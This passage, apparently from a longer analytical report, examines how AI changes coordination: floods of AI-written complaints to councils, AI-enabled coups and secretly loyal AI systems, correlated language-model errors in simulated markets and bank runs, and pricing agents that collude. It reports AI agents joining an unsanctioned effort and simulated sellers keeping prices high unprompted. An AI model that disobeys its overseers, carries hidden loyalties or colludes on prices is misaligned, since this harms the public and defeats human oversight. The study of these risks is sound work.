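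*Agentic flooding* is a newer term for AI agents causing a surge that substantially strains a public service. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes between an increase in the number of requests and an increase in the complexity of each one. The distinction matters for the remedy because limiting how many requests a person can send doesn't make each request less complex.

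Recent British reports suggest that complaints to councils have grown much more in length than in number. Deborah Evans, who leads an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that a typical complaint used to be about two pages long and that most are now around ten times that. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, adds that the longest she knew of was 200 pages. The complaints are about things like missed bin collections, social care and planning objections. Chatbots tend to turn them into legal claims, sometimes citing another country's law or inventing material.

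Requests and complaints have risen more modestly. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above the previous record. According to Haines, in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* (2025), the public services ombudsman for Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in a year, up 10%. The ombudsman's casework director partly blamed AI tools, which also gave people wrong information about the ombudsman's powers.

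An office that received 10% more complaints, each ten times as long, would have eleven times as much to read. None of these offices reported both figures, but a school superintendent in Missouri described a similar burden in *Did This Parent Hire a Lawyer?* (Prothero, 2025). Complaints that once took him 15 minutes to handle can now take three to four hours, not counting the lawyers' time. He only suspects that chatbots wrote them, though he feels sure when his careful reply gets another long message that barely addresses it.

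The evidence from courts is harder to interpret. Individuals brought 14,000 new claims to UK employment tribunals between April and June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, and 70,000 cases were open at the end of June. One founder, who expected to spend about £30,000 defending a dismissal, complained that "everyone's got a free lawyer now". But the backlog was already growing quickly. City AM's *Inaccurate AI submissions strain overloaded Employment Tribunal* reported a 32% rise in open cases in early 2025, and the official figures did not list AI as a cause.

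Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* notes that benefit appeals have increased by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared in 2022. Here too, the timing alone doesn't establish the cause, because a change in how officials decide claims could also cause such a rise. Staff impressions can also mislead, because councils recognise AI-written complaints partly by their length. They may count a long complaint by a determined resident as AI-written and miss a short one by a chatbot.

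If these figures are representative, most people who could now complain with very little effort still don't. AI seems to have changed how much people write more than whether they write. That could change as agents take over the remaining steps. Computer Weekly's writer asked an agent whether the council tax on a house was fair. It replied that the house was in a higher tax band than all its neighbours and suggested next steps. The writer stopped there, but estimated that a full appeal would have taken one click and cost about 12p.

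These cases show that effort was limiting demand, but they are only indirect evidence about joint action because nearly all the complainants acted alone. But some offices are responding in ways that affect organised groups. An MP's office has stopped answering campaigns in which supporters click a button to send a ready-made letter, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. Britain's information regulator says that a request drafted by AI is still valid, but it lets authorities refuse repeated, near-identical requests in some cases. An honest campaign that sends the same letter a thousand times may therefore get no answer, while one that uses a language model to vary the letters is harder to recognise as a campaign.

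Public consultations could also become less informative, even if a real person sends every letter. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a well-argued letter no longer shows that its writer knows and cares about the subject once anyone can produce one. Some councils are considering using AI to summarise what they receive. That would save reading time, but the program's mistakes would affect which residents the council hears.

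### When an action needs many people's help

An office flooded with letters can recover by changing its forms or hiring staff. Losing the friction that stops a coup could do far more lasting damage. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse.

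A soldier may refuse to join a coup because of her conscience, or because she fears prison if it fails. Either way, her refusal is a practical difficulty for the president, so needing other people's help is a kind of friction, even when that friction consists largely of their principles and fears. Better communication doesn't remove it, since a soldier who understands an order can still disobey. The law also forbids coups, but it offers little protection against someone who controls the people who enforce it.

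Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need altogether. Even dictators depend on others today, which spreads power through society. AI systems that surpassed the best human experts, together with capable robots, could replace soldiers and officials, and could be loyal to one person in a way that human staff rarely are. After a coup, strikes would lose much of their force because machines could do the strikers' work, and the new ruler could also replace the allies who helped him win.

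Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. Leaders might openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves. Someone might build AI systems with secret loyalties that survive testing and pass to later generations. A few people might have sole access to AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, and use it to seize power without first controlling the army.

Its authors say repeatedly that the argument depends on AI far beyond today's. They also expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, though rivalry between states could rush armies into using them. The protection is also weaker than one might expect from the number of people in a state. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Such plotters needed a small part of the army to help them and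 the rest to do nothing.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a related argument about ordinary politics. Governments have historically had to bargain with citizens because they needed citizens' taxes, labour and military service. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, since they need less from the public. If AI supplied much of the work and revenue that a government needs, citizens could similarly lose bargaining power, even if there were no coup and elections continued.

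Anthropic addresses this danger in its 2026 constitution for Claude, the model it develops, writing that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed "many hands" and that replacing people with AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic itself asks. This would restore a point at which a plan can fail, but not many independent ones. Soldiers can each decide whether to obey, but copies of one model would probably all refuse or all comply, depending on how its developer trained it.

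### Why substitution is different from coordination

Substitution means using AI systems in place of people whose cooperation an action used to need. It reduces the number of people who can stop a plan by refusing to take part. Suppose a general needs 500 officers for a coup. If a language model only helps them communicate, all 500 can still refuse, and they can use the same model to find out who else has doubts. If AI systems take over the work of 490 officers, only the remaining ten could stop him by refusing.

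A coup that needs all 500 officers fails if one refuses, just as a rent strike that needs every tenant does, but the coup's fragility protects everyone else. If the officers decided independently and each were 99% likely to take part, at least one of the 500 would almost certainly refuse, while all the members of a group of ten would probably take part.

Coordination still requires the consent of those who take part, but it doesn't give outsiders any say. If all 500 officers want the coup, better communication makes them more dangerous to the public. A language model that helped the general identify waverers in advance would also weaken the check that their refusal provides, even if it replaced no one. Language models can both improve coordination and replace people, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

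Technology already replaces some of the people needed for surveillance. Bankston and Soltani estimate that following a car covertly for 28 days takes 3,360 hours of agents' time, compared with four hours using a GPS tracker. The tracker saves wages, but it also reduces the number of agents who take part in the operation and could object to it.

The evidence on language models is on a much smaller scale. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a field experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Participants developed product ideas either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without help from a language model. Pairs without AI produced solutions that were 0.24 standard deviations better than those of people who worked alone without it. People who worked alone with AI did 0.37 standard deviations better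 than that same group, so the model made up for the missing colleague.

Pairs with AI did 0.39 better, hardly more than individuals with AI. But they were more likely to produce the very best solutions, so a human partner still added something. The experiment covered short product-development tasks rather than running a department, and it measured the quality of people's ideas, not their power to block one. A colleague who helps design a product might also refuse to work on it because she thinks it is unsafe, and someone who can do without her help has less need to persuade her.

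AI agents might not always obey a leader who replaced people with them, either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined one unsanctioned effort. Such disobedience should not reassure the public much, because agents that disobey a would-be ruler might not be acting in anyone else's interest.

### Who bears the cost of friction

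Friction blocks good causes as well as bad ones. It stops neighbours from swamping a planning office, but it also stops tenants from getting a roof mended and people from organising against those who harm them. It most hinders people with little time, money or education. A large landlord can pay a lawyer to write a 20-page letter, but most tenants can't.

Computer Weekly's article argues that many public services stay affordable only because confusing procedures make eligible people give up, including parents seeking help for children with special needs. It calls this unfair and politically convenient. Suppose 10,000 families qualify for some support but only 6,000 get through the application. If AI helps another 3,000 apply successfully, the budget has to grow by half. That would strain the service, but those families were already legally entitled to the support. Similarly, some of the new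 tribunal claims may come from people with good cases who couldn't previously afford advice.

Anyone who defends friction as a safeguard therefore has to explain why these people should bear the burden. Surden accepts that friction blocks harmless and useful acts along with harmful ones, and suggests a principle of "least constraint", under which society keeps preventing only the behaviour it knows to be undesirable. He proposes asking which source of friction a new technology reduces, which unwanted behaviour that friction was preventing, and what else could prevent it without restricting the technology's other uses.

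AI makes complaints to a council easier to write. Padding, invented law and mass duplication are worth preventing, but a resident with a genuine grievance should find it easier to complain than before. A council could ask for a one-page summary of what went wrong and what the resident wants, since many AI-written letters to employers leave this out. Ombudsmen have started to limit the length of complaints, and TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that some organisations are considering word limits and template forms. These are fairer than a fee, though a strict limit could still hurt someone with a complicated case.

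Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that organisers of public consultations have people vote on short statements, as on Pol.is, because a long letter then has no advantage. Officials could also invite a randomly selected panel of citizens, which makes it hard for anyone to fill the discussion with their supporters. Both methods need a reliable check that participants are real people, which would add some friction.

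People can see and challenge explicit rules. If a government can't afford to help every family that qualifies, it can narrow the entitlement and defend that decision in public instead of using a difficult form to screen families out. But explicit rules can reintroduce the old unfairness, as the filing fee and notary requirement in New York's housing court did for tenants seeking repairs.

It is also hard to decide when to legislate. Surden wants lawmakers to act before a technology spreads, because people usually notice an unwritten protection only after losing it. But early on, nobody knows which uses will be harmful, and a premature rule could block good ones. Bankston and Soltani's factor of ten might help as a trigger for review. If organising something became ten times cheaper, that would be a good reason to check what the old cost had been preventing, though it wouldn't prove that a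 new law was needed. Surden also expects it to be politically easier for people to ask to keep a protection they already had than to ask for a new one.

Friction is hardest to replace with rules when the danger is a coup. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. It also wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to check them for secret loyalties. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, whereas no leader has been able to abolish the need for soldiers by decree. Some would be harder to remove, such as oversight by a legislature or terms of service that a supplier enforces through software. Forethought argues that the safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, partly because leaders may consider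 seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity.

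## How coordinated action can do harm without malign intent

Premise 4 is that people acting together can do harm without meaning to, and that safeguards aimed at bad intent miss this harm. Testing it requires distinguishing what a group can do, what its members want, and what happens. Suppose the residents of Elm Street want less traffic outside their homes. With a language model's help, 200 of them agree on a proposal and persuade the council to close the street to through traffic. Lorries that used Elm Street then move to Oak Street, which has a primary school. The residents did something they couldn't have organised before, and they wanted only a quieter street, but children now walk to school past the lorries.

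Intent and harm can occur in any combination:

| | Harm results | No harm results |
|---|---|---|
| Malign intent | Officers seize power and jail their opponents | Officers plan to seize power, but the army refuses to join |
| No malign intent | Residents send lorries past a school | Tenants get a leaking roof mended |

A group's capability isn't in the table because it affects every cell. If organising gets easier, we might see more attempted coups as well as more mended roofs. A safeguard that detected malign intent perfectly would stop both groups of officers, but it wouldn't stop the residents or the tenants, because neither group has malign intent. Premise 4 matters only if cases like Elm Street are common or serious enough to worry about.

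The line between the rows isn't sharp. Elm Street's residents would be happy if the lorries disappeared. The plumbers who fix a price don't wish their customers ill either, but the extra money they want is money their customers lose. If malign intent included knowingly gaining in a way that harms others, far fewer harms would count as unintended. But the definition would also cover a baker who opens a shop opposite a rival, so a safeguard based on it would stop a lot of ordinary business.

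### The harmless torturers

Someone who inspects acts one at a time can miss even a terrible harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can notice, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

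The torturers are clearly still doing wrong, and Parfit considered two explanations. Pain may be able to get worse by an amount too small to notice, so that each torturer adds slightly to the suffering of a thousand people and inflicts as much in total as he used to inflict on one. Or each may act wrongly because he knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit at first preferred the second explanation because it doesn't require anyone to believe in pains that nobody can notice. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) changed his mind and argued that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain the wrong.

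The torturers presumably mean to hurt people, so their case doesn't support Premise 4. In the later draft, Parfit replaced them with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who don't repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Many people suffer from the fumes, but no single driver makes a noticeable difference to anyone, and none of them wants to hurt people.

Parfit's earlier book describes a similar case, in which fishermen share a lake. To use invented numbers, suppose each of 1,000 fishermen can catch ten more fish by ignoring a limit, but doing so reduces the others' total catch by 100. Each of the others loses about a tenth of a fish, which is easy to dismiss. If all 1,000 ignore the limit, each gains ten fish and loses about 100. In his story, the fishermen never do anything they believe to be wrong, yet they end up unable to feed their children.

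Parfit also pointed out that the effect of one act sometimes depends on how many other people act. In a simple model of car fumes, each car does about the same damage however many others are on the road, so an engineer could estimate the harm from one car. But if a council office can read 50 letters a week, the first 50 do no harm and the rest make somebody wait, so nobody can tell from a single letter whether it does harm.

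On Parfit's earlier view, someone acts wrongly as part of a group only if she knows the relevant facts and believes that enough others will do the same. A resident who asks a chatbot to help with one letter usually doesn't know how many neighbours are also asking. The company that runs the chatbot could find out, at least for its own users.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers often divide the risks from AI into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harms that arise because a technology changes the situation in which people act. Such structural harm comes from the way many people or organisations interact, even if none of them intends it and nothing malfunctions.

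The European railways of 1914 are one possible example. On one interpretation of the First World War, their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this account is right, the railways did harm while working as their designers intended.

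Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one person had behaved differently. The danger may disappear if a terrorist gives up his plan or an engineer fixes a faulty sensor, but in a structural case the risk would stay roughly the same even if one person acted differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

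By this test, the risk from a higher limit on coordination is mainly structural. If one Elm Street resident drops out, the other 199 still get their street closed. The higher limit also puts pressure on people who never wanted to organise. Once Oak Street's residents hear about the campaign, they need one of their own or they may get all the traffic, and then the next street needs one too. This can all happen without anyone misusing a language model or any model malfunctioning.

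But structural harm can overlap with the other kinds. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though the death had looked like an accident caused by poor computer vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared it would make the car look bad beside its competitors when they wanted to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

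Calling harm "structural" can also excuse people too easily. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. But much unintended harm comes from negligence. If the council closed Elm Street without checking where the lorries would go, Oak Street's parents could reasonably blame it, even though it had no malign intent.

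### Who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI into six types, according to who created the technology and what they expected. The first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers cases where no company, army or other unified group is primarily accountable for creating the technology. In the next two, such a group exists but expected the technology to have either little effect on society or a large effect without substantial risk. In the fourth, willful indifference, the group foresaw the harm and accepted it as a side effect of making money or gaining influence. The last two types are deliberate attacks, one by criminals and the other by states.

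Four of the six types therefore involve no aim to harm anyone, though this doesn't show which types are most common or do the most damage. The classification also concerns the people who make a technology rather than those who use it, so what Elm Street's residents wanted doesn't affect it.

The same traffic problem could belong to any of the four categories. If the residents use half a dozen competing chatbots, perhaps no single company is accountable. If they all use one company's letter-writing tool, built just to save people time, the effect is bigger than the company expected. If the company sold the tool to help people campaign, the effect is worse than it expected, like Critch and Russell's example of a popular product that creates problems and solves them only for its users. If Oak Street's parents complain and the company changes nothing because the tool sells well, it has become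 willfully indifferent.

Finding someone to hold responsible can be hard even when the harm is obvious. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI, including the spread of responsibility among a system's provider, the organisation that deploys it and its users. When a safeguard depends on identifying a culprit, investigators may instead find several people who each did a small and fairly reasonable part.

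### Acting alike without agreeing

Elm Street's residents deliberately pursued a shared aim and overlooked its side effects, but people who consult similar AI systems can do harm together without sharing any aim. Critch and Russell imagine a chatbot that suggests a lunch break in Central Park. One person who takes the advice has a pleasant walk, but if a million copies of the chatbot give a million people the same advice, the park is horribly crowded.

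The visitors' choices are correlated but not coordinated, since each would have gone to the park even if the others had stayed at home. They would have been better off adjusting to one another, because many would have gone somewhere else if they had known about the crowd. The chatbot has made these people get in one another's way without raising the limit on what they can do together.

Correlated behavior can become something closer to joint action once people notice it. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, more than half of people in their twenties use a chatbot that often tells them to distance themselves from whatever is causing them stress. On her own, a user might briefly think about quitting her job or leaving college and then forget it. But she finds that several friends are thinking about the same thing, so it seems more acceptable, and whole groups of friends leave together.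 The developers had tested the chatbot for six months and found that users almost never regretted using it, but they hadn't recruited groups of friends for the test.

The statistics of averages explain why similar advice can be dangerous. If a thousand people guess the value of a share independently, their mistakes largely cancel out, but shared mistakes don't. Suppose N traders each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

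(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

As more traders join, only the independent part of their errors averages out. If each trader is typically wrong by $10, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically wrong by $1. If the traders' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is typically wrong by about $5, and adding a million more traders barely helps.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether language models share errors in this way. They asked seven models how they would trade in 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's decisions that the price gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models. These remaining decisions were more alike in pairs of more capable models. Having the same developer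 made no significant difference, so buying models from several companies may not protect a market much. Averaging the remaining decisions across any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's.

These results come from only seven models, and the 21 pairs overlap because each model belongs to six of them. The decisions that remained after removing the effect of the price gap weren't necessarily mistakes, since two models might respond sensibly to the same analyst's view.

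Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market for one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Copies of one language model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. For all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as language models made up more of the market, because the copies' matching estimates were accurate.

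In another version, every trader read eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value of the share was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of language models, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than in markets with only random traders. When the comments were mixed, all of the models' trades pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, only 68% of trades did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

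This was close to a worst case, because all the traders read the same false claim, with an instruction to trade on a lower figure. Each condition also had only three runs. Someone might have written such comments to move the price, which would be malign intent. But a check on the traders wouldn't reveal that intent, because each of them was only trying to price a share.

Simpler trading programs have already caused a similar problem. Critch and Russell describe the flash crash of 2010, in which programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

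### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Depositors can do harm together without a shared adviser. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day, according to a Federal Reserve review cited in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026). Fu, Xu and Ren note that each withdrawal was understandable on its own. Together, the withdrawals made the bank sell assets faster and helped push it towards failure.

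A small invented bank shows why. It has 100 depositors with $100 each, so it owes them $10,000. It holds $1,000 in cash and bonds that will eventually pay $9,500 but would fetch only $8,000 today. If everyone waits, the bank will have $10,500 and can repay them all. If everyone asks for their money today, it can raise only $9,000, so the first 90 depositors get their money and the last ten get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to wait has no reason to withdraw her money. But if she expects a run, she should try to be among the first 90, even though she would much rather the bank survived.

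Unlike the visitors to Central Park, these depositors respond to one another, but they aren't trying to achieve anything together. A run can be so fast partly because depositors don't have to agree on a plan or trust anyone to keep a promise, as tenants holding a rent strike do.

Easier communication could make bank runs worse. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) describes a simulation in which a language model made the depositors' decisions. Runs were more likely and faster when depositors had more connections. Trouble also spread more strongly between banks that shared depositors, even when the second bank was healthier. The simulation is a proof of concept rather than a forecast, but it suggests that a technology can speed up people's collective behaviour without helping them reach any agreement.

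Fu and colleagues put agents built on seven leading language models into three simulated financial settings. The first was a bank run, in which 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. In the second, eight lenders decided whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets would pay out only later. In the third, 15 backers could each pledge one unit to a project that needed 14. No agent had instructions to cause trouble, and each setting could end well if enough agents cooperated. In one version, the agents couldn't communicate or make agreements. In another, they could form coalitions, whose members promised to leave their money in. Each model played five games in each version of each setting.

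| Setting | Failures without agreements | Failures with coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 27 of 35 | 9 of 35 |
| Lending | 29 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
| Crowdfunding | 8 of 35 | 5 of 35 |

Crowdfunding failed less often because an agent that hesitated didn't damage the project. An agent that withdrew money from the bank left less for everyone else, which gave them more reason to withdraw too. In the lending games, 26 of the 29 failures without agreements came before any of the borrower's assets paid out.

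The failure rates are weak evidence about real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which failure was a serious possibility. Results also varied greatly by model. Without agreements, the bank survived every game with DeepSeek but failed every game with four other models. Besides letting agents talk, the coalition software locked in members' money and required notice from anyone who wanted to leave. Real depositors would need a contract or a regulator to impose these restrictions.

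Still, better coordination made the harm less common. Elm Street's residents did harm because they could organise, and a higher coordination ceiling would make campaigns like theirs easier. But it could also help depositors agree to keep their money in the bank, and the depositors did harm because they couldn't organise. The bank runs and the misled traders therefore support the claim that people can do serious harm without meaning to, but they don't show that easier coordination causes it.

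*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which groups of AI agents did harm by acting together. For example, sellers gradually came to keep prices high without being told to. Warning the agents to behave fairly was often not enough to stop such behaviour when it benefited them. This is closer to the evidence needed to support Premise 4, though it concerns AI agents rather than people who use language models to organise.

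### How much intent still matters

Malign intent remains one of the best reasons to worry about a particular group. The organisers of the twentieth century's genocides and wars of conquest intended them. If most of the worst things people have done together were deliberate, a safeguard that catches only deliberate harm could still prevent much of the worst damage. Some unintended harm, such as the traffic on Elm Street, is a real problem but easy to fix, since the council only has to move a few bollards.

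Intent also helps predict who will use a new capability and how long they will keep trying. Suppose an attempt at a harmful joint action has a 5% chance of success. A group that stumbles into it once will probably fail, but a group that wants the harm and tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The group that wants the harm will also look for ways around obstacles, whereas many of Elm Street's residents would accept a different plan if someone told them about the school.

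But people can persist in doing harm without wishing it on anyone. The fishermen will keep overfishing even after they see the stocks fall, because each of them gains by it. The plumbers have a similar reason to keep trying to fix their prices. For this kind of harm, asking who profits may be more useful than asking who is malicious.

How many of history's worst cases we attribute to malign intent also depends on how we define it. Atlantic slave traders wanted profit and knew how much suffering they caused to get it, so what Critch and Russell call willful indifference describes them better than accident does. If we count such people as having malign intent, deliberate harm accounts for nearly all the worst cases; otherwise, indifference accounts for some of them. Under either definition, a safeguard designed to detect only people who want others to suffer would have missed the slave traders.

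The worst outcomes people might cause unintentionally are still speculative. Critch and Russell tell a story in which fully automated companies trade mostly with one another and gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need, without anyone planning it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that an AI catastrophe needs no hostility or intent to harm. But they say that evidence of severe disruption doesn't establish that humanity would die out or permanently lose control, because each further step needs its own argument. A crashed market or a failed bank is therefore only weak evidence for harm on that scale.

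### What a single request can show

A developer that checks each request to its language model separately may not prevent joint harm, because each request can be harmless even when their combined effect is not. Suppose residents run 100 letter-writing campaigns in a year, and five of them overwhelm the offices that receive the letters. Every letter in all 100 campaigns is polite, accurate and sincere. If the developer picks a campaign at random and reads one letter from it, the chance that the campaign will overwhelm an office is still 5%, because the letter would look the same either way.

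In other cases, a single request can reveal more. One careless member of a plot may tell the model what the plot is for, and harm that adds up, like exhaust fumes, can be estimated from one act. But when nobody means any harm and the damage depends on the number of letters, the developer would have to know how many are coming and how many the office can read. Refusing to help with such letters wouldn't solve the problem, because it would block 95 harmless campaigns to stop five harmful ones.

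## Coordination at the expense of outsiders, and the response to it

If a developer can't recognise a harmful campaign from any single letter, the people it harms may have to defend themselves. Premise 5 is that they won't organise fast enough to offset the harm. The plumbers' customers could compare quotes, complain to a regulator or band together to find a cheaper supplier, and language models could help them do all of this. The premise holds if the models help the plumbers more than their customers, or so much sooner that the customers lose a great deal before they react.

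Partial coordination is coordination within one group that harms people outside it. Vitalik Buterin described the problem in *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020). He thinks the world would be far better off if everybody worked together than if nobody did, but that not every step from one to the other is an improvement. When all the sellers in a market agree to raise their prices, for example, more people are coordinating than before, and their customers pay more. His other examples include citizens who make sacrifices for a country that is waging a war of conquest, and people who sell their votes.

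Vote-selling shows how deals can each suit the people who make them and still do great damage together. Suppose a policy would earn a company $200,000 but cost 10,000 voters $100 each, or $1 million in total. One vote almost never decides the result, so a voter who sells hers for $10 gives up practically nothing. The company can buy a majority for $50,010 and make a large profit. Everyone who sold a vote ends up $90 worse off, and everyone else loses $100. A secret ballot prevents this because voters can't prove to the company how they voted.

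Buterin also points out that collusion is hard to recognise from a single act. In his example, independent sellers might charge between $5 and $10, depending on their costs, and colluding sellers between $8 and $13. A price of $8.75 could come from either group. The law therefore forbids the agreement rather than the price, and a customer with one quote can't tell whether she is a victim of collusion. She would need to compare many quotes over time, which a language model could help her do.

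### Four barriers to collusion

A handful of companies often run most of the computers behind a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. These companies can easily agree on routine upgrades, but they rarely coordinate to attack the ledger. Buterin gives four reasons: they may have moral objections, their negotiations may fail, some of them may defect, and outsiders may organise against them. Language models could affect each one differently.

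Some people refuse to collude because they think it's wrong. A plumber who asks a chatbot to write a price-fixing proposal may get a refusal and a reminder of the law, which would strengthen that reluctance. But if she tells an AI delegate to get her the best price it can, she may never have to decide whether to collude.

Negotiations over a collusive deal can also collapse when members demand special terms for taking part. Of the barriers to collusion, language models probably weaken this one most, since they can explore many possible deals with thousands of people at once. But holdouts can still be a problem when a deal needs everyone's consent.

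Even after the members of a cartel agree, somebody may cheat or report them. A model that reads everyone's quotes can catch cheats sooner, but it may also keep a complete record of who agreed to what, which is very useful to a member who decides to go to the authorities.

Finally, outsiders can fight back. After a hostile takeover of the Steem blockchain, its users copied the software and started a new version called Hive, where they deleted most of the coins used to vote for the takeover. The attackers lost money and the community carried on without them. That response was possible because anyone could copy the software. The plumbers' customers don't have that option, so they would have to attract new plumbers to the region or persuade some of the existing ones to stop cooperating with the rest.

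### How many sellers can hold a price together

A standard model of repeated pricing shows how much it could help a cartel to detect cheating sooner. Suppose n identical sellers share a monopoly profit of M in each period. A seller who slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns M in each period until they notice. They then start a permanent price war, and nobody earns any profit.

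Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar that arrives one period from now. A seller who keeps to the agreement earns M/n in every period, which is worth

M/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = M/(n(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth M. The agreement therefore holds if M/(n(1 − δ)) is at least M, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a discount factor, δ, of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, and ten need at least 0.9. The largest cartel that can last has 1/(1 − δ) members. Suppose a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If cheating takes a year to discover, at most ten sellers can hold the price. If it takes a month, the monthly discount factor is 0.9^(1/12), or about 0.9913, and the limit rises to 114.

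A cartel that can catch cheats may still fail if its members report it. The last column of the table assumes that each member independently has a 2% chance of reporting the cartel in any year.

| Time to discover cheating | Largest stable cartel | Chance that nobody reports it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 82% |
| One month | 114 | 10% |
| One week | 494 | Less than 0.01% |
| One day | 3,464 | Practically zero |

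A language model that checked everyone's prices daily could therefore remove thousands of sellers' temptation to cheat, but their cartel would almost certainly be too large to stay secret. The 2% figure is invented, and members might report less often if they feared retaliation. A secretive intermediary could also tell each plumber only what to charge, leaving her with little evidence against anyone else.

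The model fits plumbers poorly in other ways. A real plumber can't serve a whole region, so she gains much less by cheating than she would in the model. But the other 4,999 plumbers wouldn't start a price war if she undercut them, so to deter her they would need a way to punish only her, such as refusing to pass on work.

Customers can organise to make cheating on a cartel more attractive to its members. They could pool their orders and offer a year's contract to the first seller to undercut the others. The other sellers may notice within a month, but by then they have lost a year's business. In the model, the largest stable cartel falls from 114 members back to ten. Customers would also have a reason to join the buying group if only its members got the lower price, the kind of separate reward Olson thought large groups needed.

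### Why every majority can fall apart

The people a group leaves out can sometimes win over one of its members. Suppose three streets share a $900 grant, and any two can outvote the third on how to divide it. They start with $300 each. Streets A and B then vote to take $450 each and leave C with nothing. C offers A $600 to change sides, which leaves C with $300 and B with nothing. B can now offer C $600, and so on.

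No division can stop this. Call the whole grant 1 and the three shares a, b and c. Any two streets can take the whole grant, so they will change a division that gives them less than 1 between them. A stable division would therefore need

a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1 and a + c ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the three shares would have to sum to at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to share. Buterin thinks this instability helps explain why no political system is ever fully satisfactory.

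The proof assumes that forming a new majority is free, but a high enough cost changes the result. Two streets with equal shares already have $600 between them. If agreeing on a new division costs them $300 or more in meetings and paperwork, they gain nothing by taking the whole $900, so the equal division is stable. If a language model cuts that cost to $50, they gain $250 by excluding the third street, and the equal division is no longer stable.

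Easier bargaining would also help the excluded street respond, but if that street succeeded, another would be left with nothing. The excluded street can respond only because it has a vote to offer. The children who walk past the lorries on Oak Street have nothing to trade, so easier bargaining doesn't help them unless someone with a vote takes up their cause.

### Pricing agents that collude without an agreement

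Sellers who use language models to set prices may be able to coordinate without agreeing on anything. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) simulated a market in which two competing firms each set prices with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The agents couldn't exchange messages, but each saw the other's past prices and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, adds tests of a newer model.

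Each unit cost 1 to produce. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing only its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt also included an instruction not to undermine profitability, while the other included a statement that a firm usually sells more when it undercuts its competitor.

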